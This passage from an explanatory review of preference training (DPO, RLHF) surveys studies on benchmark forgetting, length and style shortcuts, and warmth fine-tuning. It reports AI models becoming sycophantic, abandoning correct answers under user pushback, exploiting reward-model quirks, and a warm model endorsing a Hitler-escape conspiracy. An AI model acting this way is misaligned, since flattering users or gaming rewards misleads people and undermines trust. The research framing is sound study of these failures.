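Some of the mathematics gain may come from longer answers. When the developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair for the Instruct models, scores on MATH and AIME fell. But length is unlikely to explain the whole gain. For the Think models, DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. If DPO had only made the model more consistent, it would have raised the single-attempt score but not this share.

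The developers also compared DPO with SFT on the same chosen answers, using a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Further SFT lowered the model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO instead raised it to 72.9. The chosen answers were not poor examples, since the Qwen model that wrote them averaged 83.2, but the developers suspect that the Think model had already learned from better ones. SFT trains a model to imitate everything in an answer, including its flaws, whereas DPO mostly trains it on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

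The training method therefore matters, because a model learns different things from the same data under SFT and DPO. The effect of DPO depends on the contrast between the two answers in each pair. When the Olmo developers first updated their data with stronger models on both sides of each pair, scores did not improve over the older data, which they attributed to a lack of contrast. Adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst answer fixed this. The subject of the prompts predicted the results poorly. In one trial, adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores.

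### The same algorithm with different pairs

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO on some pairs that differed only in formatting and others that differed in quality. For the formatting experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with a known number of bold section headings. Before this training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
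|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| SFT | 3 headings | none used | 4.4 |

When the preferred answer in each pair had one more heading than the rejected one, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the pairs had more than three. DPO had taught it to use more headings, and nothing in the pairs limited how many.

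The quality experiment started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. After training, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. MATH rose from 31.2 to 42.6 and TruthfulQA from 46.8 to 57.7, and only the basic HumanEval score fell, by 1.8 points. The trained model also beat the 3-billion-parameter model on some benchmarks, including IFEval, where its score rose from 71.3 to 78.6 and the smaller model scores 64.0.

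In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained it with the preference labels reversed, the score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. The changes are small, but the two runs used the same prompts, answers and algorithm, and differed only in which answers were labeled as preferred.

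Pairs that differ in quality can still end up teaching mostly style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two models also differ in habits such as using bullet points. Suppose the model that writes all the chosen answers shows some habit at a rate of $p_c$, and the model that writes all the rejected answers shows it at a rate of $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that habit could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

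$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen answers come from a model that uses bullet points 90% of the time and the rejected answers from one that uses them 30% of the time, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. DPO can then reduce its loss by learning to use bullet points, without learning what makes an answer correct. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

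Curci and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The original preference data, which drew on many models and an LLM judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the same prompts with answers from a single pair of models changed the average by −0.1 points. Results were similar on other small models. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the gain in most cases.

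This conflicts with the result of Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on answers from a single pair of models and matched the results of training on the original data. The experiments differ in the size of the trained model and in the models that wrote the answers, so it isn't clear when a model relies on the shortcut. In Çalık and Akkus's pairs, the shortcut is always available, because tone alone identifies the chosen answer.

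A preference dataset can also teach a difference that no reader would notice in its pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 11 ways of objecting and 1,000 MMLU questions that every tested model answered correctly at first. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% afterwards.

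The training data contain no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn of conversation, and the researchers found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind many of the chosen answers is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the small model behind the rejected ones. The rate of giving in reached 35% when the researchers trained only on pairs from these two models, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

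Blank and colleagues then replaced DPO with six other methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers. All six made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO had, while SFT on the chosen answers increased sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO. Whether only manner changes therefore depends on the content of the pairs, meaning every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, rather than on the particular preference algorithm. The developers of Olmo 3 had built their pairs to improve reasoning, but training on them also made the model back down when it was right.

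## When does preference training lower benchmark scores?

Preference training lowers benchmark scores when the new style conflicts with what a test requires, or when training changes the weights more than is needed to teach the preference. Very unequal answer lengths, pairs that the starting model already ranks strongly, and too many passes through the data can all cause this excess change. Some score drops shrink or disappear when the prompt shows the model what kind of answer the test requires, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability.

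### The first measurements

Ouyang and colleagues documented early losses in benchmark scores when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, and their score, F1, measures the overlap between an answer's words and the expected words. The translation score is BLEU, and the HellaSwag score is a percentage.

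| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Not everything fell. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% after RLHF.

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, which added a third term to the usual objective:

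$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The setting γ controls the weight of the pretraining text, and a value of 27.8 worked for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Mixing in this text doubled the training time. It recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation but little of the loss on DROP, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

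A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times its default. SQuAD and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and mostly asked for open-ended writing.

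A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported a different pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where the effect depended on model size. They applied RLHF to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, without an SFT stage and without mixing in pretraining data. On an average of seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt had no examples and about the same when it had some. Programming scores followed the same pattern, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

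Bai and colleagues are cautious about the effect of size because their crowdworkers had judged answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the data were closer to on-policy for the largest model than for the small ones. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also lost points on all four tests in the table, despite its size.

The effect of preference training on benchmark scores also depends on the starting model. Both groups compared their assistants with pretrained models, which improve a good deal just from learning to answer the question asked. An instruct model already has that gain, so training it for style can raise its scores less and lower them more.

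### Correct answers in the wrong format

Suppose an IFEval-style prompt asks at what temperature water boils on top of Mont Blanc, and requires the answer to contain no commas and end with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" A formal model might answer "Water boils at approximately 84 °C at the summit. Any other questions?" and meet both requirements. A chatty model might answer "Cooler than you'd think! Around 84 degrees, so your pasta will take a while. Any other questions? 😊" This answer gives the same temperature but fails both requirements, because it has a comma after "degrees" and an emoji after the final phrase. It would also fail under IFEval's looser scoring, because removing asterisks or the whole first or last line doesn't produce a passing answer.

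A typical style dataset has no pairs that teach the model to drop the style when an instruction rules it out. This could explain part of the IFEval losses after training on the human-like pairs. Developers can check by sorting the failures by instruction type. Failures to follow instructions about commas, word counts and endings suggest that the style itself is the cause. If the model also starts replying in the wrong language or leaving out required sections, training has probably harmed instruction following more broadly.

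The same conflict can affect tests that look nothing like IFEval. One DROP question gives a city's population by age and asks which group had the second most people. The expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes "That would be people aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its eight words match. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

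So a correct answer in a full sentence gets little more than half marks.

### Length

Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, a long answer has more influence on the DPO margin than a short one. Kim and colleagues separate this effect from the rest. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-ratio per token in the chosen and rejected answers, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ their lengths in tokens. The margin is then

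$$m = |y_w|\,\bar r_w - |y_l|\,\bar r_l = \underbrace{\bar r\,\Delta\ell}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell}_{\text{per-token quality}}$$

where $\Delta\ell = |y_w| - |y_l|$ is the difference in length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the two answers, and $\bar r$ is the average of the two per-token log-ratios.

Suppose a chosen answer has 120 tokens and a rejected one has 200, and training makes every token in both about 2% less probable, a log-ratio of −0.02 per token. The quality term is zero because the per-token log-ratio is the same for both answers. But the length term is −0.02 × (120 − 200), or 1.6, so the margin widens and the loss falls, even though both answers are less probable than before and the model has learned nothing about what makes the chosen one better. If the chosen answer were the longer one, making every token slightly more probable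 would also widen the margin.

Style pairs can have this problem whenever one style is consistently shorter. Kim and colleagues also argue that a large difference in length makes the change to the weights larger without adding information about the preference. That part of their argument is incomplete because the total number of tokens also matters. Two 500-token answers are the same length, but they contribute many more token gradients than answers of 20 and 60 tokens.

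### Pairs the model already ranks strongly

Kim and colleagues' other warning sign is the gap between the two answers' average log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

A large gap in either direction counts as risky. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the risk score weights positive gaps by 0.75 and negative ones by 0.25, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count as riskier than pairs it misranks by the same amount. For example, a pair with a gap of +0.4 has a risk score of 0.3, and one with a gap of −0.4 has a score of 0.1.

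To test both signs, they used the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences that Bai and colleagues had collected. These are not style pairs. People chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one, which then became the rejected answer. The study has two measures:

$$F = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad R = A(\pi_\theta) - A(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$C$ is the average score on MMLU, IFEval, ARC Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K, and forgetting, $F$, is how much $C$ falls. $A$ is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and alignment gain, $R$, is how much $A$ rises.

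The researchers sorted the pairs by risk using three scores: the gap, the difference in length, and the similarity of a pair's vocabulary to that of general benchmark data. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. For each score, they divided the sorted pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama on each group. Each cell shows forgetting, then alignment gain, in percentage points.

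| Group | By reference gap | By length difference | By similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

All five groups are the same size, so the differences can't come from the amount of data. Reference gap shows the clearest effect. Its highest-risk group caused by far the most forgetting and produced about half the alignment gain of the others, so leaving those pairs out seems to have no downside. Forgetting also tends to increase with length, but less consistently. Similarity to benchmark data hardly predicts forgetting, but the model learned the preference less well from pairs that resemble that data.

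Small differences in the table mean little. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one more right or wrong answer changes the five-test average by 0.12 points, which is more than the total loss in the lowest-risk group.

A developer can compute the gap for every pair before training by running the starting model over the data once. For style pairs the typical gap is probably negative, since an instruct model tends to assign higher probability to formal prose than to slang. Under Kim and colleagues' weighting, a negative gap is less dangerous than a positive one, but they chose the weights for a different kind of data.

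### Training on a selected 5%

Kim and colleagues combined the three scores into a selection method called BALIGN. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds them up and, by default, keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. The table compares training on all the pairs, on a random 5% and on the selected 5%. The cells again give forgetting and alignment gain.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
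|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

The selected pairs gave the least forgetting in every row and slightly more alignment than the full dataset. But most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. For Llama on helpfulness, training on the selected 5% instead of all pairs reduced forgetting by 4.49 points, and a random 5% achieved 3.26 of those points. On harmlessness, a random 5% achieved 4.34 of the 4.49 points. Selection improves alignment more reliably than it reduces forgetting.

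The individual benchmarks weaken the case for selection a little further. These are Llama's scores for the helpfulness data:

| Benchmark | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |

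Training on the selected pairs gave an average score 1.23 points higher than training on random pairs, but 1.1 of those points come from nine HumanEval problems, and the random pairs did better on IFEval. The evidence that training on all the pairs lowers scores is much stronger. The losses follow a familiar pattern, with MMLU down by less than 3 points and IFEval down by almost 10. GSM8K also fell by 8.6 points, so ordinary chat preferences can lower math scores too.

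Training on a small dataset can still cause forgetting. Selective DPO, one of the rival methods in the study, keeps the pairs on which a separately trained DPO model has the lowest loss, which are roughly the easiest ones. With 5% of the helpfulness data, it gave Llama the highest alignment gain in the comparison, 5.64 points, but also caused 5.18 points of forgetting, nearly as much as the full dataset. This fits the finding that pairs the model already ranks correctly cause the most forgetting.

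In an ablation that removed one score at a time, removing either the reference gap or the length difference made forgetting worse. Llama's alignment gain on helpfulness fell from 4.61 points to 2.39 without the similarity score, 3.37 without the reference gap, and 4.31 without the length difference.

Two features of the study probably overstate BALIGN's benefits. Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on held-out data that included questions from the benchmarks they used for testing, so a developer worried about some other ability might see less benefit. Alignment gain also shows whether a model ranks two existing answers correctly, not whether its own answers have improved. The held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and gains from preference training do not always transfer fully to other data. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity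 Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used DPO to train a Llama model to summarize Reddit posts. The model's win rate against human summaries rose by 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news articles.

### Too much training, or the wrong beta

Three passes in batches of 128 update the weights about 1,030 times with all 43,835 helpfulness pairs, and about 50 times with 5% of them. The random 5% kept most of the alignment gain on Llama, which suggests that much of the longer run was unnecessary. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that DPO and its variants often came close to their best results on 13 benchmarks with a small part of the data.

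Returns also diminish within a training run. During RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. Past about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training also began to give higher scores than a second one fitted to separate data, a sign that the assistant was exploiting quirks of the first. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell over the run from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with pretraining data in the mixture.

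In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five passes over about 73,000 general preference pairs. They compared DPO, SimPO (a variant that needs no reference model), and their own method, MMPO. The main term in MMPO's loss makes both answers in a pair more probable, the chosen one more strongly, and a second term resembles DPO's loss. After each pass, they measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and had two LLM judges compare the model's answers with those of its starting version.

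The model with the highest benchmark accuracy often did not have the highest win rate. Each cell below gives benchmark accuracy, then win rate, both in percent.

| Model and method | Best benchmark average | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 360M, DPO | 36.6 / 57.1 | 35.0 / 71.8 |
| 360M, MMPO | 36.6 / 66.5 | 36.5 / 67.5 |
| 1B, DPO | 47.7 / 46.6 | 43.7 / 51.5 |
| 1B, MMPO | 46.7 / 64.0 | 43.9 / 67.3 |
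| 8B, DPO | 59.2 / 64.0 | 57.4 / 64.5 |
| 8B, MMPO | 56.4 / 57.1 | 54.8 / 63.4 |

As the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gained its last half point of win rate, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. DPO still did better than MMPO on both measures at that size, although Najafi and Fyshe conclude that MMPO preserves general ability better than the alternatives while matching or beating them on preference. Their conclusion holds for some of the small models. SimPO did worst overall. On the smallest model, its win rate fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%.

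DPO's results depended heavily on β. With β = 0.01, the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% over the five passes. Yet a common selection rule, choosing the β with the highest reward accuracy, would have picked 0.01 for every model. Reward accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward. Kim and colleagues also varied β, from 0.01 to 0.5, and found, as expected, that models generally learned more of the preference at lower values but kept less of their general scores. A β of 0.1 was a good compromise.

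*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a more troubling relation between preference and reasoning. Pollanen trained three pretrained 7-billion-parameter models with DPO for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, then tested them on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, sycophancy and negation. A probe's score is positive when the model gives the correct continuation a higher probability per token than the wrong one.

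For Llama 2 7B, the settings with the widest preference margins had the lowest logic scores (correlation −0.91). For Mistral 7B, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27). Mistral's logic score rose above zero only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, and near the edges of that band, changing the random seed could flip its sign. For Qwen 1.5 7B, scores changed smoothly.

Pollanen describes a larger β as putting more pressure on the model to fit the preferences, while the usual reading is that it keeps the model closer to the reference. Both readings have some basis. The usual one holds over a long run, but β also multiplies the gradient, so in a run of 200 steps a larger value may push the model harder toward the preferences. In his Mistral runs, the margin was 1.4 at the smallest β and 8.3 at the largest.

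The logic result comes from three probes, so it is better evidence against choosing a model by its margin than for any particular value of β. The paper also reports that GSM8K accuracy on Mistral peaked at β = 0.02 while logic was strongly negative, but its table gives a logic score of −0.02 there, which is practically zero.

Pollanen also tested whether lowering β partway through training could undo the damage. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of +0.29. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. He concludes that exposure to a higher β does lasting harm. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and he didn't compare it with models trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so over-training could also explain the lower score.

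### When the chosen answers become less likely

Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the chosen answer less probable, matters most for tests that need a long chain of correct steps. If a model gets each step of an eight-step mathematics problem right 97% of the time, it solves the problem in about 78% of attempts. If training lowers the figure to 95% per step, the success rate drops to 66%. Such a change would barely affect the score on a multiple-choice test like MMLU, because that score stays the same if all four options become less probable by the same factor.

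*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that after DPO, an instruct version of Llama 3 fell from 68.7% to 54.5% on GSM8K, while its MMLU score went from 67.1% to 67.3%. SimPO caused nearly the same loss on GSM8K. Two methods that also train the model to imitate good answers, CPO and SLiC-HF, left its GSM8K score at 67.8% and 68.2%, respectively.

When the researchers tracked CPO during training, the probability of the chosen answers fell despite the imitation term, because the contrast with the rejected answers outweighed it. So the similar term in Maiya and colleagues' loss does not guarantee that the chosen answers stay probable. An imitation term may protect mathematics scores in some other way, perhaps by limiting how far the probability falls.

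The starting model also affects whether scores fall. Saeidi and colleagues ran DPO on 40,000 preference pairs, starting from a Llama model that had only been through SFT, and its GSM8K score rose from 39.2% to 45.1%. A model that solves few problems can improve from almost any preference for clearer answers, but the same kind of training can disrupt the careful way of answering that an instruct model has already learned.

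Wrong labels lower scores much further. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, DPO reduced the model's GSM8K score to zero. Under the same conditions, the model still had a usable score after training with their own method, which teaches it to imitate a third, high-quality answer.

### Lost abilities and changed defaults

A benchmark score measures how a model responds to a particular way of prompting. If the score drops after preference training, the model may have become worse at solving the problems, or it may have started to skip the working, add a friendly sentence or put the result where the scoring program doesn't check for it. Both changes are worse for the user, but a better prompt can fix the second.

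One test is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues ran their benchmarks without examples and with them, and the table shows, in that order, how much each 175-billion-parameter model's score differed from GPT-3's.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | −11.7 / +0.6 | −14.5 / −7.5 | −12.3 / −1.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | −6.6 / −3.9 | −20.6 / −17.8 | −4.5 / +0.2 |
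| French to English | −2.0 / −4.9 | −14.8 / −13.4 | −4.6 / −3.2 |

SFT lowered the model's DROP score by 11.7 points when the prompt contained no examples, but there was no loss when it did. The model could still answer the questions but had stopped doing so in the expected form. With RLHF, most of the loss on SQuAD and translation remained even with examples. Adding pretraining data recovered much of that loss. It appeared to fail on DROP, but the gap there shrank from 12.3 points without examples to 1.9 with them, so the problem was mainly the way the model answered by default.

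The original and preference-trained models must get the same examples in their prompts, because examples usually help the original model too. If the trained model's score recovers fully, it still has the ability, but a partial recovery does not prove that the rest is lost, because a different prompt might have recovered it.

The most direct check on a style-trained model is to use a system prompt that asks for its old style, such as plain, formal answers that show all the working and follow the required format exactly. Reading 50 failed answers by hand also quickly reveals correct results that the scoring program missed. For mathematics, a developer can sample 32 answers to each problem from both models. If the trained model gets at least one correct answer on as many problems as the original did, it has become less consistent but can still solve the problems.

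Another check is to fine-tune both the original model and the preference-trained model briefly on a few dozen solved problems. If the preference-trained model catches up almost immediately, it probably still had the ability, because so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch.

A test's format can also make its results misleading. Bai and colleagues wanted to measure gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, the models were less than a tenth as likely to continue with a gendered word, so the few remaining cases would have been mostly noise. The researchers rewrote the sentences so that both the original and the RLHF-trained models would naturally continue with a gendered word, and found that their biases closely matched.

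## Does a warmer style make a model less accurate?

A warmer style can make a model less accurate, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself. In the best-known experiment, the error rates of five models rose by about seven percentage points after training on warmer answers, and rose more when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. A later study trained smaller models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone, and their scores fell about as much. Both studies relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Preference data can also teach a model to agree with users, because people often prefer answers that match their views.

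### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started from a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, such as factual, technical and creative ones, and kept 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to be warmer, instructing it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals.

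The researchers then fine-tuned five instruct models on the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They used LoRA at rank 8 for the four open models. The answers' warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and another 125 that checked whether the models would promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, were reworded to be about a relative of the user. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

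The warm models had higher error rates on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a logistic regression that allowed for differences between models and question sets, warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

The University of Oxford's press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* includes an example in which a user asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped from Berlin to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he killed himself in his bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore the subject together, and said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

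Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. These expressed a feeling, described the user's relationship with the model, mentioned high or low stakes, or stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
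|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, so the effect of emotion came mostly from sadness.

The rows for false beliefs combine a general increase in errors with an increase in sycophancy, meaning agreement with or flattery of the user at the expense of accuracy. The warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the question contained neither a belief nor an emotion, according to the estimate that accompanies those rows. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore reflect increased sycophancy.

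### Seven points, or ten to thirty?

The abstract of the *Nature* article gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The averages for the four question sets are all below 10, and those for sadness and false beliefs are only slightly above 10. The range presumably describes the worst combinations of model, question set and added text. It is a poor guide to the increase in errors on ordinary questions.

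The range is nevertheless quoted more often than the average. Oxford's press release lists the range first among the findings and omits the 7.43-point average. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also repeats the range without the average in its review of research on chatbot language.

Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17.4%, that is a rise of 7.4 points, but 74% more errors. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the average relative increase was 60%. Summarizing "10 to 30 percentage points" as "10 to 30% more errors" would therefore overstate the typical rise if read as points and understate it if read as a relative increase.

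The press release uses both percentage points and relative percentages. Its next finding, that warm models were "around 40% more likely" to agree with false beliefs, is a relative increase. It fits an 11-point rise if the original models were wrong on about 27% of those questions. The article itself reports that emotional cues increased errors by 19.4%, but this is how much the gap between warm and original models grew, from 7.43 to 8.87 percentage points.

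### What else could explain the errors?

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether training had made the models worse in general. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests on the other four models would have seen no problem. But MMLU's exam-style questions and GSM8K's school math problems don't involve users who are upset or mistaken.

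The warm models' shorter answers explain little of their higher error rate. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference therefore accounts for about half a point. Including length in the regression reduces the estimated effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most important check was a control with the opposite tone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. After this "cold" training, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. An earlier version of the article, *Training language models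 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this control for only two models.

Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt for the same three models instead of fine-tuning them. Errors rose again, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest came when the user stated a false belief, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. Since the models' weights didn't change, these errors can't be a side effect of fine-tuning.

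The researchers define a warm style to include validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone. Validating a person's feelings is close to agreeing with the person, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Training on a dataset of jokes and contractions might have had a smaller effect on accuracy.

### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the warmth study did not include a model trained on the original, unrewritten answers. Some of the loss in accuracy might therefore come from training on those conversations, whatever their tone.

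They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size (15,870 conversations) and made three versions. The no-tone version kept the original answers. The warm version rewrote all of them using Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt. The adaptive version set the tone by subject, so answers about code stayed direct and replies about personal troubles became warm. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each version: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3.

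Each cell below lists the changes in score, in points, after training on the no-tone, warm and adaptive versions, in that order. MASK tests whether a model under pressure makes statements that contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 / −7 | −5 / −9 / −5 | −14 / −5 / −12 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 / −6 | −9 / −6 / −7 | −3 / −2 / −2 |
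| MedQA | −2 / −3 / +2 | −3 / −4 / −5 | −10 / −9 / −10 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 / −9 | +1 / −3 / +8 | −27 / −23 / −17 |
| MASK | −16 / −8 / +20 | +32 / +34 / +37 | −26 / −11 / +4 |

The first three rows use question sets that also appear in the warmth study. Averaged over those nine comparisons, scores fell by 6.3 points for the no-tone version, 5.9 for the warm version and 5.8 for the adaptive version. These losses are close in size to the ones Ibrahim and colleagues found, but warmth did not increase them.

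Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, since the models were trained on long chats with ChatGPT but tested on single questions. The original answers were also off-policy for all three models, which can cause forgetting.

### Comparing the two controls

A little algebra shows what each control can establish. Let $t$ be the change in error rate from training on these conversations in their original tone, $w$ the further change from making the answers warm, and $k$ the further change from making them cold. The experiments measured these totals:

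$$\text{warm: } t + w \qquad\quad \text{cold: } t + k \qquad\quad \text{no-tone: } t$$

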